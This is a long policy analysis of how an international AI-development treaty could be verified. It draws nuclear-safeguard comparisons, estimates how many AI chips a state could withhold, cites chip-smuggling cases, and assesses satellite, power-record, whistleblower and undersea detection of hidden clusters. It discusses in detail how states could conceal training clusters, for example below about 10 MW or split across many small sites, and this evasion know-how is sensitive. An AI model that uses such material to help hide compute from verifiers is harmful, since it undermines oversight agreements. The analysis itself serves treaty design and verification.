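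The nuclear record supports a limited version of the displacement argument. Monitoring declared facilities did not stop determined governments from pursuing weapons at undeclared ones, and for two decades the IAEA was poorly equipped to detect such work. No one knows how many of those governments would have used declared facilities without monitoring. The record also gives some support to the view that having to hide deters violators, since every secret program in an NPT member state ended or became known before it produced a bomb.

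Iran's secret enrichment went on for nearly two decades without producing a weapon, so even very late discovery was useful. Inspectors might have less time to discover violations of an AI treaty, because a hidden cluster of 500 H100s could need only weeks to finish a training run that the MIRI draft prohibits.

### Uranium and chips

A state with a secret enrichment plant can make bomb material from natural uranium, which it may be able to mine at home, and comprehensive safeguards don't require it to account for uranium at the mine. The chips for a hidden cluster, however, have to come from one of a few manufacturers, so a verifier has a much better chance of cutting off the cluster's supply of chips than the IAEA has of cutting off a secret plant's supply of uranium.

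Chips are also easier to count than uranium, which can be a gas, a powder or a solution, and some of which sticks to the pipes. A chip is a single object that can carry a serial number, so an inventory of 100,000 chips should be exact. Krawec suggests a confidential hardware report for each data center, modeled on the nuclear inventory list, but rates its feasibility as low until an international body has the power to demand one.

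Nuclear work is also easier to detect than computing in other ways. Enrichment scatters distinctive particles that inspectors can collect by wiping surfaces with a cloth, sometimes long after the work has ended. Reactors emit antineutrinos, particles that no practical shield can stop. Christensen and colleagues calculated that during the North Korean crisis of 1994, a five-tonne detector 20 meters from a reactor would have given strong evidence, by two independent methods, if North Korea had secretly replaced the reactor's core in 1989. The detector would have to stand near a known reactor, so it wouldn't help find a hidden one, but it could reveal past activity that inspectors had missed. Computing uses electricity and produces heat, but so do many other industries. Once someone has removed the chips from a building, no residue like uranium dust remains to show what they did there.

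The most important difference between nuclear and AI inspections is in what inspectors must check at declared sites. Nuclear inspectors can learn a great deal by checking that material is still in place and that nobody has enriched it further, but a violator can break an AI treaty using chips that are never moved or altered. Baker found no nuclear precedent for checking what a computer has been used for. The excellent record at declared nuclear facilities is therefore a good sign for counting chips, but it provides little evidence about whether inspectors could detect forbidden training runs on them.

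Declared chips are also more tempting to misuse than declared uranium. A government with a civil nuclear program usually has to build another plant or reconfigure an existing one before it can make bomb material, whereas a government with a large declared data center already has what it needs for a forbidden training run. Unless monitoring of the computing itself is good, AI violators would have less reason to leave declared sites than nuclear violators did.

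### How much doubt is acceptable

Inspectors can never prove that a country has no secret facilities, so governments must decide how much doubt to accept. The dispute over inspections in the 1963 test-ban talks shows how political that decision can be.

Seismometers could not always distinguish an underground nuclear test from an earthquake. An inspection could settle the question, but it also gave the other side a chance to spy. A cheater could make detection harder still by exploding the bomb in a large underground cavity, which muffles the shock. Drawing on Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification, Daley explains that American opponents of a complete ban assumed conditions that would suit a cheater, while supporters emphasized how hard it would be to dig the cavity, contain the explosion and hide the other signs. Scientific evidence could narrow the range of reasonable answers,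 but it couldn't determine how much risk was acceptable.

The 1963 treaty did not ban underground tests, which were the hardest to verify, so the United States and the Soviet Union moved their testing underground. This was displacement too, although neither country was cheating. If an AI treaty exempted small clusters or inference because they were hard to monitor, governments would probably make full use of the exemption.

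Detection has improved greatly since then. An international network of about 300 stations now monitors for nuclear explosions, and it detected all six of North Korea's known tests. Scientists from many countries spent two decades developing and testing the ideas behind the network before governments agreed on a treaty. That treaty, a comprehensive test ban that the network would verify, opened for signature in 1996 but is still not in force because several countries that must ratify it have not done so.

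Negotiators of an AI treaty would similarly have to decide how large a hidden training run the verifier must be able to find, how quickly, and with what probability. Daley expects some objections to expose real flaws and others to demand certainty in order to kill the agreement. A standard that deters violators may also fail to satisfy a legislature. In the invented payoff example, a 19 percent chance of finding a hidden cluster was enough to make building one unattractive, but a senator deciding whether to ratify the treaty might consider only the 81 percent chance of missing it.

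## How many chips could be kept out of the declaration

The number of chips an owner can keep off the register limits the size of a hidden cluster. Published estimates of that number range from 10,000 to about 3 million H100-equivalents. Much of the spread comes from different assumptions about how many chips the world will have when a treaty begins. The estimates are fairly close when expressed as shares of the world's stock.

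### Counting the world's chips

The best public count comes from the research group Epoch AI, which bases it on chip makers' revenue, analysts' estimates and press reports. Using its data, Koopmanschap and Barten put the world's stock at 20.2 million frontier AI chips. That figure is actually in H100-equivalents, the unit used in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, so the number of physical chips is smaller. One Google TPUv7 chip, for example, counts as 2.3 H100-equivalents.

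Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million to the companies that own them. It attributes another 1.12 million to Chinese companies as a group, and the remaining 3.36 million belong to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace much of that remainder too, leaving about a million with no known owner. They treat that million as a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster.

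Seven companies account for almost exactly the whole 15.7 million. Epoch AI estimates that five of them, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, together held 71 percent of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives figures for the other two, CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, and the AI developer xAI.

| Owner at the end of 2025 | Millions of H100-equivalents |
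|---|---|
| Five largest US cloud and internet companies | 14.3 |
| CoreWeave | 0.85 |
| xAI | 0.55 |
| Chinese companies, excluding smuggled chips | 1.12 |
| Chips smuggled into China (central estimate) | 0.66 |
| Everyone else | 2.7 |

The smuggled chips come out of the 3.36 million because Epoch AI assumes that smugglers got them through server makers and smaller cloud companies rather than the biggest buyers. "Everyone else" includes dozens of small cloud companies, projects backed by governments outside the United States, and Tesla, which reported 120,000 H100-equivalents in September 2025. Public data doesn't list all these owners, but their governments could probably identify most of them.

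A verifier using public data couldn't find a hidden cluster by subtracting the known chips from the world total. Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026) reports that in April 2026 the organization discovered it had counted Oracle's Nvidia chips twice, which had inflated its world total by about a million H100-equivalents, or 5 percent. That error was as large as Koopmanschap and Barten's unexplained remainder. A hidden cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents would be only 0.5 percent of the stock.

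Nuclear inspectors have the same trouble at large plutonium plants, but a verifier of an AI treaty could do better. Chip manufacturers have records of how many chips they have made and sold, and a verifier with access to those records could get a nearly exact total. It would then have to match each chip to a location.

### Known owners, unknown locations

Epoch AI knows who owns 78 percent of the stock but has located the data centers for only 15 percent, about 3 million H100-equivalents, partly because it has looked only for large sites. Knowing who owns a chip also often doesn't tell you much about where it is. American companies build data centers in many countries, and *AI Chip Owners* doesn't try to break down their chips by country. It also counts rented chips as the cloud company's, so a developer such as Anthropic can use a great many chips while owning hardly any.

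Chips also spend months between the factory and the data center. Nvidia records a sale when it delivers to its immediate customer, which is often a company that builds servers and sells them on. Epoch AI estimates that manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, of which about 16 million were running, assuming a three-month delay between sale and use. The other 4 million would have been in server factories, warehouses and unfinished data centers. If inspectors counted only the chips in working data centers, they would miss about a fifth of the stock, and a government could explain missing chips by saying they hadn't arrived yet.

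A company can own a large number of chips whose location is unknown. Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between 2023 and November 2025, but Nvidia's catalog of the hardware at Megaspeed's sites listed about 86,000. Bloomberg's reporters suggested that the other 50,000 might have gone to China. No court has established what happened to them.

Unlike Epoch AI, a verifier under a treaty would have the power to make chip owners answer questions. Inspectors could compare a company's declaration with its purchase orders, shipping papers and tax returns. To leave some of a big American company's chips out of the declaration, the US government would need false accounts and a fair number of accomplices.

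China's stock is harder to check from outside. Epoch AI has no breakdown of Chinese owners and assigns all of Huawei's AI chips to Chinese customers as a group. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) reports that Huawei overtook Nvidia in 2025 as China's largest source of AI computing, at least by rated speed, so American sales records cover a shrinking share of China's stock.

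### Estimates of what a state could withhold

MIRI's reply to critics gives one researcher's guess that between 10,000 and 500,000 H100-equivalents would escape monitoring, though it says nobody really knows. The guess covers chips that a government hid before the agreement. It also covers ordinary gaming chips bought in bulk and modified, though the researcher thinks other governments would easily notice that. The range is 0.05 to 2.5 percent of the chip stock at the end of 2025.

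The AI Futures Project made a more specific estimate for Plan A. Its median estimate was that China could divert roughly 0.5 percent of the world's AI computing without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation, with an 80 percent confidence interval of 0.1 to 1.4 percent. The estimate assumes that China begins a competent effort one year before the deal and that the United States carries out its side of the plan well. The group thinks the United States could probably divert a similar amount, but it studied that case less closely.

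Plan A's percentages, applied to the 2025 stock, give a range of 20,000 to 283,000 H100-equivalents, with a median of about 100,000. That is well inside MIRI's range, so the two groups have similar expectations of how much a violator could hide, though they disagree about what a treaty should do. Plan A's own numbers are much larger because its deal comes later, when more chips exist. The scenario has about 200 million H100-equivalents in the world at the start of 2029, and the same percentages of that stock give 200,000 to 2.8 million.

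Readers of Plan A have quoted several other figures, which are easy to confuse.

| Figure | What it describes | Equivalent for a stock of 200 million |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 percent | Existing chips left over if the two governments track 98.5 percent | 3 million |
| 1.5 million | Median estimate of a hidden project's computing, before allowing for detection | 0.75 percent |
| 0.5 percent | Approximate median share of world computing that China could divert | 1 million |
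| 500,000 | Size of the hidden project in one branch of the scenario | 0.25 percent |

The 1.5 million and the 0.5 percent are probably the same estimate, since 0.5 percent of 300 million is 1.5 million. The stock would grow from 200 million to 300 million in about six months at the scenario's average growth rate, so the deal may start a little later than the date of the 200 million figure. The 1.5 percent is a separate estimate. The 500,000 is an assumption made for the story, below the median but within the range.

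All of these figures include clusters that a verifier would find later. Even the 0.1 to 1.4 percent range assumes only that the diversion itself leaves no clear evidence. The project's members think other governments would very likely detect a cluster of 500,000 chips, though they are less sure of this than of their other conclusions.

Half a percent of the world's AI computing would be a large amount for China to hide. It is about 6 percent of all the AI computing in China at the end of 2025, including smuggled chips, and 1.4 percent of the world's total would be about a sixth. Half a percent of the world's total is only 0.7 percent of what five American companies own. The United States could hide that many chips in its accounts more easily, although its companies also have auditors, shareholders and employees who might reveal them, including by talking to reporters.

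Koopmanschap and Barten's limit of about a million chips is 5 percent of the 2025 stock, which is above both groups' ranges. They based it on how many chips the public records fail to explain, rather than on how many a government could hide. A government could exceed this limit by also taking chips from a company whose ownership is well documented and helping the company falsify its declaration.

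### Evidence from smuggling

The best evidence of how chips go missing comes from American export controls, which have given Chinese buyers a reason to smuggle since October 2022. IAPS's early study *AI Chip Smuggling into China* found smuggling "to a limited extent" and warned that it might grow. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought about 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Around 160,000 of these arrived in 2024 and 480,000 in 2025.

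Epoch AI made the estimate in two ways. It first listed cases from indictments and investigative journalism, which totaled nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. It lowered this figure because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have reached China, then raised it to account for undiscovered smuggling. This gave a median of about 530,000.

The second method multiplied a range of dealer numbers by a range of sales per dealer and added some chips for buyers who arrange their own imports, which gave about 700,000. Reporters had found between 70 and 100 dealers offering banned chips inside China, and one described a single order for 2,000. The two results are reassuringly close, but both ranges are very wide.

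The least well-supported number is the share of chip smuggling that has been discovered. Nobody has measured it. Epoch AI uses a median of 25 percent, based partly on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud, and considers anything from 10 to 80 percent plausible. A verifier estimating its own chance of detecting diversion would have to make the same kind of guess.

Two cases make up almost 90 percent of the alleged total. One is Megaspeed's missing chips. In the other, US prosecutors have charged employees of the server maker Supermicro with selling $2.5 billion of Nvidia hardware, about 141,000 H100-equivalents, to a company that passed it on. According to the indictment, that company lacked the space to store or use what it ordered, and a network of brokers sent most of the servers to China. Prosecutors specifically allege that $510 million worth arrived there in April and May 2025.

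The smallest case on the list involved a college student and six chips. In another, a broker placed a $120 million order for 2,400 chips, which was so large that Nvidia staff had to visit and check the installation. Epoch AI still counts those chips as diverted, so a single inspection soon after delivery may not be enough.

Smuggling on this scale tends to leave records. When investigators catch a repeat offender, they can often reconstruct the earlier shipments, which is one reason Epoch AI thinks authorities detect a larger share of chip smuggling than of some other illicit trades. Under a treaty, discovering a diversion a year late wouldn't undo it, but the verifier would learn roughly how many chips to look for.

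A government collecting chips for a hidden cluster would leave reporters much less to find than these smugglers did. The dealers had to find customers, and they could do so fairly openly because reselling the chips is legal in China. A state supplying its own secret project wouldn't need to advertise. But a treaty would require systematic tracking of chips after their sale, which nobody was doing when the smugglers were at work.

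Smuggled chips could also become a hidden cluster. If only a quarter of the 660,000 have been discovered, about 500,000 H100-equivalents are in China without any American record of who has them. That equals the top of MIRI's range and, at 2.5 percent of the 2025 stock, exceeds the top of Plan A's. The Chinese government wouldn't have to smuggle in any more chips, but it would still have to find these, take them from the companies using them and keep those companies quiet.

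### The price of a hidden cluster

At the 2025 price of about $31,000 per H100-equivalent, 10,000 H100-equivalents would cost $310 million and 100,000 would cost $3.1 billion. The price depends on how the buyer gets the chips. In the smuggling cases, an H100 cost about $25,000 from a legitimate supplier and about $50,000 on the Chinese black market. Newer chips offer more computing for the money, and the hardware in the Supermicro case cost about $18,000 per H100-equivalent.

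| Size in H100-equivalents | Newer chips at the legal price ($18,000) | H100s in 2025 ($31,000) | H100s on the black market ($50,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | $180 million | $310 million | $500 million |
| 100,000 | $1.8 billion | $3.1 billion | $5 billion |
| 500,000 | $9 billion | $15.5 billion | $25 billion |

Buildings, power and secrecy would be extra. Chip prices often exclude servers and networking too, as Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* points out.

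Most universities, start-ups and poor countries couldn't afford even the smallest cluster in the table, but a large technology company could. A cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents would have cost about 4 percent of Meta's $72 billion in capital spending in 2025. The American and Chinese governments could afford any cluster in the table, and several smaller rich countries could afford a cluster of 100,000.

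Some criminal groups might also have the money for a hidden cluster but be unable to obtain or use one. One reader asked MIRI what would stop a Latin American drug cartel from starting a superintelligence project with chips that the treaty had made useless to their owners. The MIRI researcher replied that the chips would keep much of their legal value, since owners could still run existing models under monitoring, and that governments would crack down on smuggling. The researcher also thinks that few people know how to do frontier AI development and that social pressure would keep most of them from joining a cartel.

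A government that withholds chips its companies already own doesn't have to buy any, and mainly gives up what those chips would have earned. In checking its figures for CoreWeave, Epoch AI assumes that an H100 rents for $2 an hour and is in use 80 percent of the time. On those assumptions, 100,000 H100s would bring in about $1.4 billion a year. Losing that would matter to a company but would hardly deter a great power that thought its security was at stake. In the payoff model, hardware therefore adds little to the cost of the hidden route for the two states a treaty most needs to restrain.

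### Before and after the treaty begins

A government can withhold chips most easily before the treaty starts, when nobody has to account for them. Plan A's estimate gives China a one-year head start, but serious negotiations could well last longer and would be hard to keep secret. A government that expected strict monitoring might start setting chips aside during the talks, and some displacement would then happen before inspections began.

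Once the treaty is in force, inspectors can monitor new chips at a few factories. MIRI suggests installing cameras, counting components at each stage of production and checking that workers dispose of defective parts. Besides processors, memory and lithography, Koopmanschap and Barten identify advanced packaging as a bottleneck. TSMC also dominates this step, which joins a processor to its memory. If tracking failed, governments could stop production. Koopmanschap and Barten don't expect anyone to be able to build a secret factory for frontier chips in the next few years. Plan A assumes it will take about ten years for untrackable computing to become feasible, according to *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026).

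China's factories would be the most important to watch, because the Chinese government has the most influence over them. Huawei shipped 132,000 H100-equivalents in the last quarter of 2025, or 3 percent of the world total, according to figures published by Voronoi. If China hid a tenth of those chips, it would have about 13,000 H100-equivalents, more than the low end of MIRI's range.

The longer governments wait, the more chips a violator can hide. World capacity grows by a factor of 3.3 a year, according to Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity doubles every 7 months, Epoch research finds*. At that rate the stock would be about 67 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026, and Plan A's median share would be more than 300,000 instead of 100,000. The stock would also grow by almost half during the 120 days that the MIRI draft gives states to collect their chips, so either inspectors would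 need to be in the factories from the first day or production would have to stop.

Rapid growth helps a verifier because old gaps in the records soon become less important. If manufacturers started recording the location of every new chip now, before any treaty, and growth continued at 3.3 times a year, those records would cover 70 percent of the world's capacity after one year and 91 percent after two. Governments could require these records without agreeing on any limits to AI. A violator could still have many unrecorded chips, but the verifier would have far fewer old sales to investigate.

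Hidden chips also wear out, but MIRI knows of no good estimate of how fast, and Epoch AI says only that AI hardware generally lasts several years and that the exact figure is controversial. Cankaya and colleagues used a rate of one failure per 50,000 hours that a chip runs. At that rate, if every failure destroyed a chip and the owner couldn't replace it, a cluster of 100,000 chips running constantly would have about 84,000 left after one year and 42,000 after five.

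Real losses would probably be slower at first, because technicians can repair many failures and take parts from broken machines. If the cluster lost 5 percent of its chips a year, 77,000 would remain after five years. A government keeping the chips as insurance could also leave them switched off until it needed them. A decade of constant use could wear out much of a hidden cluster, but a project that needed only a few months would lose few chips.

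## Whether a hidden cluster would be found

A violator that has withheld enough chips still has to run them somewhere without another government noticing. The difficulty depends mainly on how many chips it puts in one place. A site with 100,000 H100s uses about as much electricity as 100,000 American homes, while 100 H100s fit in a shipping container. Most published evidence on detection comes from data centers that nobody was trying to hide, so a verifier should expect to do worse against a violator.

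### Satellite images and heat

A verifier can use satellites without anyone's permission, and the largest AI data centers are easy to recognize from above. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* describes their usual features: a huge building with a flat, pale roof, an electrical substation, rows of identical backup generators, and cooling towers with big circular fans. An analyst can pick these out in images where each pixel covers 50 centimeters. A warehouse may have a similar roof, but it has trucks around its edges and lacks the electrical and cooling equipment.

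These features vary, however. In hot countries the substation may be indoors, and water-cooled chillers, which chill the water used to cool the computers, usually are too. The Federation of American Scientists looked mainly at sites of at least 50 to 100 megawatts (MW), and smaller data centers often occupy existing buildings without the usual features. Images also don't show how many chips a building contains.

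The cheapest commercial images cost about $15 per square kilometer, so imaging all of China once would cost around $144 million. A great power could afford that even without its own satellites. Deciding which of millions of buildings to examine more closely is harder.

In 2025 Joshua Clymer built a program that identifies data centers in satellite images. Koopmanschap and Barten report that it found every data center in its sample above 10 MW, or roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents. It missed all four sites below 10 MW (3.2, 1.2, 0.5 and 0.5 MW), one of which was a small university cluster.

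The pattern is clear, but little evidence supports it. Nobody had tried to conceal the sites in the sample, and Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their 10,000-chip figure rests on this one analysis. They don't give the size of the sample. If it had 20 large sites, a program that finds only 86 percent of such sites would have a 5 percent chance of finding them all. They also don't report how often the program mistook an ordinary building for a data center, which matters a great deal when searching a whole country.

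Aircraft can take sharper pictures than satellites, both from above and at an angle. But these pictures also show only the outside of a building, and a state can close its airspace to the aircraft.

Heat is another clue, since nearly all the electricity a cluster uses becomes heat. Satellites differ greatly in how much detail their heat sensors capture, as Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026) explain in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*. Each heat pixel from the Landsat-8 satellite is 100 meters across, so a building for 10,000 H100s, at about 2,000 square meters, would fill only a fifth of one. The commercial satellite HotSat-2 can distinguish objects 3.5 meters across, day or night. But even a sharp heat image shows only that a building uses a lot of energy, which is also true of a foundry.

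### Electricity and supplier records

Electricity records could also help a verifier find a hidden data center, because its demand stays high around the clock, while most commercial buildings use much less power at night. But cold stores, telephone exchanges, paper mills, smelters and cryptocurrency mines also have high demand day and night. The US government has identified 137 cryptocurrency mines with a combined capacity of 10,275 MW, or an average of 75 MW each. That is enough to power about 60,000 H100s, so a verifier looking only at the size of the load couldn't tell a mine from a data center.

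Getting electricity records also requires the utility's cooperation, and a utility in the violator's own country may take orders from the government. A state could also generate power on site instead of using the grid. This would once have looked odd, but Koopmanschap and Barten note that American policy may make it normal for data centers.

Better chips will weaken this clue further. According to Epoch AI's *Google Omaha*, a Google site in Nebraska ran about 199,000 H100-equivalents on 237 MW in September 2026, or 1.2 kilowatts each. Epoch AI expects the site to run 904,000 on 395 MW by the third quarter of 2028, or 0.44 kilowatts each. At that efficiency, 10,000 H100-equivalents would need only 4.4 MW, well below the size at which Clymer's program succeeded, and a 10 MW site could hold about 23,000. This helps only a violator that can get new chips, because chips withheld before the treaty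 will still use as much power as they do now.

Supplier records could show who has bought transformers, generators, chillers and network switches, but only if suppliers share them. Many customers also buy this equipment for innocent reasons. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* cites an estimate that more than 80 percent of data centers' electricity goes to work other than AI. Financial investigations might work better against companies, because a private buyer in a market economy would have trouble hiding a purchase of AI hardware worth hundreds of millions of dollars. A government, however, can pay from a secret budget.

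Baker and colleagues treat satellite images, supplier records and news reports as supplements to other methods, because a competent violator could get around each of them. They still think these methods are useful together. A violator that tries hard to hide from satellites probably needs unusual construction work, and so more contractors who might reveal the project.

### Four sizes of cluster

Koopmanschap and Barten compare clusters of different sizes, assuming ordinary H100 hardware.

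| Size in H100-equivalents | Power | Cooling equipment | What looks similar |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100–130 MW | Large arrays of cooling towers or chillers | Very large data centers, smelters, the biggest cryptocurrency mines |
| 10,000 | 10–13 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | 335–1,325 data centers worldwide, plus factories and cryptocurrency mines |
| 1,000 | 1–1.3 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Somewhere between 1,325 and 30,000 data centers, plus hospitals, hotels and supermarkets |
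| 100 | 100–130 kilowatts | Ordinary air-conditioning units | 10,000–30,000 data centers, plus millions of other commercial buildings |

The data center counts come from a 2023 estimate that probably misses many Chinese and corporate sites.

Detection gets much harder below 10,000 H100-equivalents because smaller clusters can use more common cooling equipment. A cluster of 10,000 fits in a fairly small building but needs a cooling tower, which is much more common on large buildings. In the United States, 43 percent of commercial buildings larger than 18,500 square meters have one, compared with 3 percent of smaller buildings. A cluster of 1,000 can be cooled by the same air-cooled machines as a hospital, and a cluster of 100 needs only the kind of air conditioner found on 43 percent of American commercial buildings.

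Even at 10,000, though, the unusual cooling only narrows the search. In a country with five million smaller commercial buildings, the 3 percent with a cooling tower would number 150,000. Analysts would have to look at these buildings, but they could dismiss most of them because a data center's towers are taller and stand on the ground in rows.

Koopmanschap and Barten think a verifier could find most unconcealed sites down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents. If a violator is actively hiding its cluster, they rate satellites, aircraft and electricity records as only partly effective at 100,000 H100-equivalents and ineffective at 10,000. They conclude that a verifier could not rule out hidden clusters of 10,000 to 100,000, although one of 100,000 would be difficult to hide. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, a state that already had 5,000 AI chips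 could probably hide them in one place.

Both judgments rely on public research, and intelligence agencies may be able to do better. But researchers who use public sources to look for data centers have trouble finding them even in the United States, where builders need permits and local newspapers report on them. In 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, Epoch AI says that some sites are too obscure to appear in any news story or database, and that the many sites below 100 MW could add up to a lot of computing power.

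These limits are a serious problem for a strict treaty. Applied to the 2025 stock, Plan A's median estimate of what China could withhold is about 100,000 H100-equivalents, near the top of the range where concealment might work. A cluster of 500 H100s could break the MIRI draft's training limit in a little over three weeks. It would use about as much power as the smallest sites that Clymer's program missed, and a verifier would have almost no chance of finding it from the outside.

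### People who know

Baker and colleagues put more trust in whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence. An engineer who has worked at a hidden cluster knows what it is, even if the building looks ordinary. The verifier needs that engineer to cooperate, which may be dangerous for the engineer. It also has to separate true reports from rumors, grudges and disinformation, and to distinguish a secret AI project from other secret government work.

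The chance that a hidden cluster is revealed depends heavily on how many people know about it. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google listed 1,254 for Gemini. Neither list probably includes everyone who built or maintained the data centers. Suppose each person who knows about a hidden cluster has a 1 percent chance of revealing it in a given year, independently of the others. With 300 people, the chance that at least one reveals it that year is 95 percent. With 50 people it is 39 percent, and with 10 it is less than 10 percent.

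A government would carefully choose and watch the people who work on a hidden cluster. If loyalty and surveillance cut each person's chance of leaking to 0.1 percent a year, a project of 300 people would have only a 26 percent chance of a leak in a year. Baker and colleagues also warn that AI may do more of the engineering, leaving fewer people who could leak. The project would still need people to lead it and maintain the building.

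Rewarding informants could help expose a hidden cluster. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the penalties that result from their tips, and the Senate has passed a bill to reward people who report chip smuggling. These programs work best within the country that runs them, because it is much harder to protect an informant who works for a foreign government and lives under its laws.

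Intelligence agencies can also recruit spies and intercept communications. Interception would miss the heaviest traffic in a training run, which passes between chips inside the site. Vibration sensors might reveal underground machinery, but someone has to place them near the suspected site. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore consider them useful for confirming a suspicion but not for searching a country.

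An international inspectorate would have no spies of its own, so it would depend on the intelligence governments chose to share. The IAEA has the same problem, and its investigation in Syria began with an intelligence tip.

### Hiding a cluster under the sea

In a September 2026 study, Teague and colleagues examined in detail whether a state could secretly train a frontier model on 100,000 H100-equivalents in data centers on the seabed. Companies have already put small data centers there in sealed steel capsules, where seawater cools the computers. Microsoft ran one with 864 servers off the Orkney islands from 2018 to 2020 but ended the project in 2024. The Chinese company Highlander operates commercial ones off Hainan.

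They estimate that it would need 75 to 100 capsules and 150 to 200 MW. The power figure is higher than the one in the table above because they allow for extra networking equipment and denser chips. Existing undersea cables can carry that much power, and cooling would be easier than on land.

Repairs would be the main difficulty. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 chips, unexpected failures interrupted the work 419 times in 54 days, about once every three hours. At the same failure rate per chip, a run on 100,000 chips would stop about every half hour. Technicians fix many of these faults by hand, for example by cleaning or reconnecting an optical cable, and they can't do that inside a sealed capsule. A state could install many spare parts and extra connections, but this would make the project slower and more expensive.

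An underwater cluster, if built, would be hard to find. The sea would disperse its heat, so satellites could probably detect it only in shallow or calm water. Its transformers would hum at a steady pitch, but a listening device would have to be within roughly 5 to 20 kilometers, usually inside the host state's territorial waters. Ships, wind farms and pumping stations hum at the same pitch, so the sound alone would not identify a cluster. An underwater drone with sonar could confirm whether one was there, if the host state allowed the search or failed to detect it.

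A verifier would have the best chance of finding an undersea cluster during construction. Only 14 to 17 countries can build full-size submarines, which need pressure-resistant hulls similar to the cluster's. About 60 ships lay undersea cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 of them can handle the necessary power cables. Governments can watch the shipyards from space and track the ships. Later, repair vessels returning to the same spot would reveal the cluster, unless it had been built to run without them.

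Teague and colleagues consider the sea a less likely hiding place than an underground site or an ordinary industrial building. Technicians could reach the machines normally at either, and trucks and workers arriving at a factory would not look suspicious. These sites might be easier to detect than an underwater one once running, but building them would attract much less attention. The study therefore offers some reassurance about underwater clusters but less about hidden clusters in general, because the easiest hiding place is also the hardest for satellites to recognize.

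### Many small sites

A violator could also divide its chips among several sites and connect them over the internet. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives the example of 100,000 H100s spread over 20 sites of 5,000 each. Each site would use about 6 MW, too little to stand out. If the split raised the cost of training by 30 percent, a government could easily afford it.

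Splitting a cluster also gives the verifier more chances to find part of it. Suppose one large site had a 10 percent chance of being found each year. If it were split into 20 sites, each would need a chance of about 0.5 percent, making it about 20 times harder to find, to keep the chance of at least one discovery at 10 percent. Finding one site might also expose the rest. It is unclear whether smaller sites would be that much harder to find, but the drop in detectability below 10 MW suggests that splitting could be worthwhile for some violators.

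The extreme case is a network of sites too small to require registration under the treaty. The MIRI draft forbids this, because chips that work together over a network count as a single set. But the rule would be hard to enforce, because if inspectors found one group of 16 chips, its owner could say that it was an independent, legal cluster.

Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, simulated how many such sites a violator would need to reach different amounts of training compute over two years. Two sites with $1.6 million of hardware would be enough to pass the draft's ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP. Reaching 10²⁵ FLOP would take 34 sites and $31 million, and 10²⁶ FLOP would take about 4,700 sites and $3.8 billion. The larger figures are extrapolations, since the biggest real training run of this kind used less than 10²⁴ FLOP.

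The draft currently measures clusters only by speed, so an owner can stay under the limit by using slower chips with a lot of memory. More memory lets each site hold a larger model, which makes training across sites more efficient. Rahman, who works at MIRI, proposes also requiring registration of any cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, the amount in 16 H100s. This would affect few ordinary users, because research workstations and most commercial servers have much less.

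According to MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026), the change would nearly double the cost of secretly training a frontier-scale model and require five times as many sites. Rahman's full paper puts the cost increase at about 50 percent for a 10²⁵ FLOP run. A government could afford either increase, so the extra sites matter more. Each site needs equipment, space and technicians, all of which add to the chance of detection.

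MIRI argues that a secret network would need tens of thousands of sites and that somebody would almost certainly report it. That argument is persuasive for the largest training runs, but it doesn't apply to the two-site example, which a handful of people could run and which already complies with the memory limit. The draft's training ceiling is low enough that the easiest way to break it requires very few people.

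Rahman also rates six possible countermeasures, three as less effective against states than against companies and other private groups, and three as equally effective against both.

| Countermeasure | Against private groups | Against states |
|---|---|---|
| Register of chips that also checks their location | High | Medium |
| Whistleblower programs | High | Low |
| Memory limit | Medium | Medium |
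| Inspections on suspicion | Medium | Medium |
| Limits on internet speed | High | Low |
| Monitoring of internet traffic | Very low | Very low |

Rahman recommends the first four together and rejects the last two. Limiting internet speeds would burden everybody, and a determined violator could get around it. *The Closing Window* (2026) gives a slightly more hopeful assessment of asking internet providers to look for suspicious traffic, but says a competent violator might defeat that too. It also discusses lowering the size at which clusters must register, which would mean more intrusive tracking of people with only a few chips.

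*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that if methods for training across scattered sites keep improving, frontier training could stop being physically detectable within a decade. A verifier would then have to rely on informants and on knowing where the chips went.

### How the chances accumulate

A weak search can still succeed if it goes on long enough. A 10 percent chance of finding a particular cluster each year gives a 41 percent chance of finding it within five years and a 65 percent chance within ten, if the years are independent.

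The chances of discovery probably aren't independent from year to year, because a good hiding place in the first year is usually still good in the fifth. Suppose half of all hidden clusters are careless, with a 19 percent chance of discovery each year, and half are careful, with a 1 percent chance. The average in the first year is still 10 percent. Over five years, the verifier finds 65 percent of the careless clusters and 5 percent of the careful ones, or 35 percent overall. Over ten years it finds 49 percent overall, compared with 65 percent if the years were independent. In the worst case, the verifier finds one cluster in ten in the first year and never finds the others.

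The risk of discovery also changes over the life of a project, and it is especially high during construction because of the crews, deliveries and new equipment. If the chance of discovery is 30 percent in the year of construction and 3 percent in each of the next four years, the total over five years is 38 percent. A violator that finished building before the treaty began would face only the 3 percent annual risk, or 14 percent over five years. Governments that expect to negotiate a treaty should therefore start watching construction now and keep the old images.

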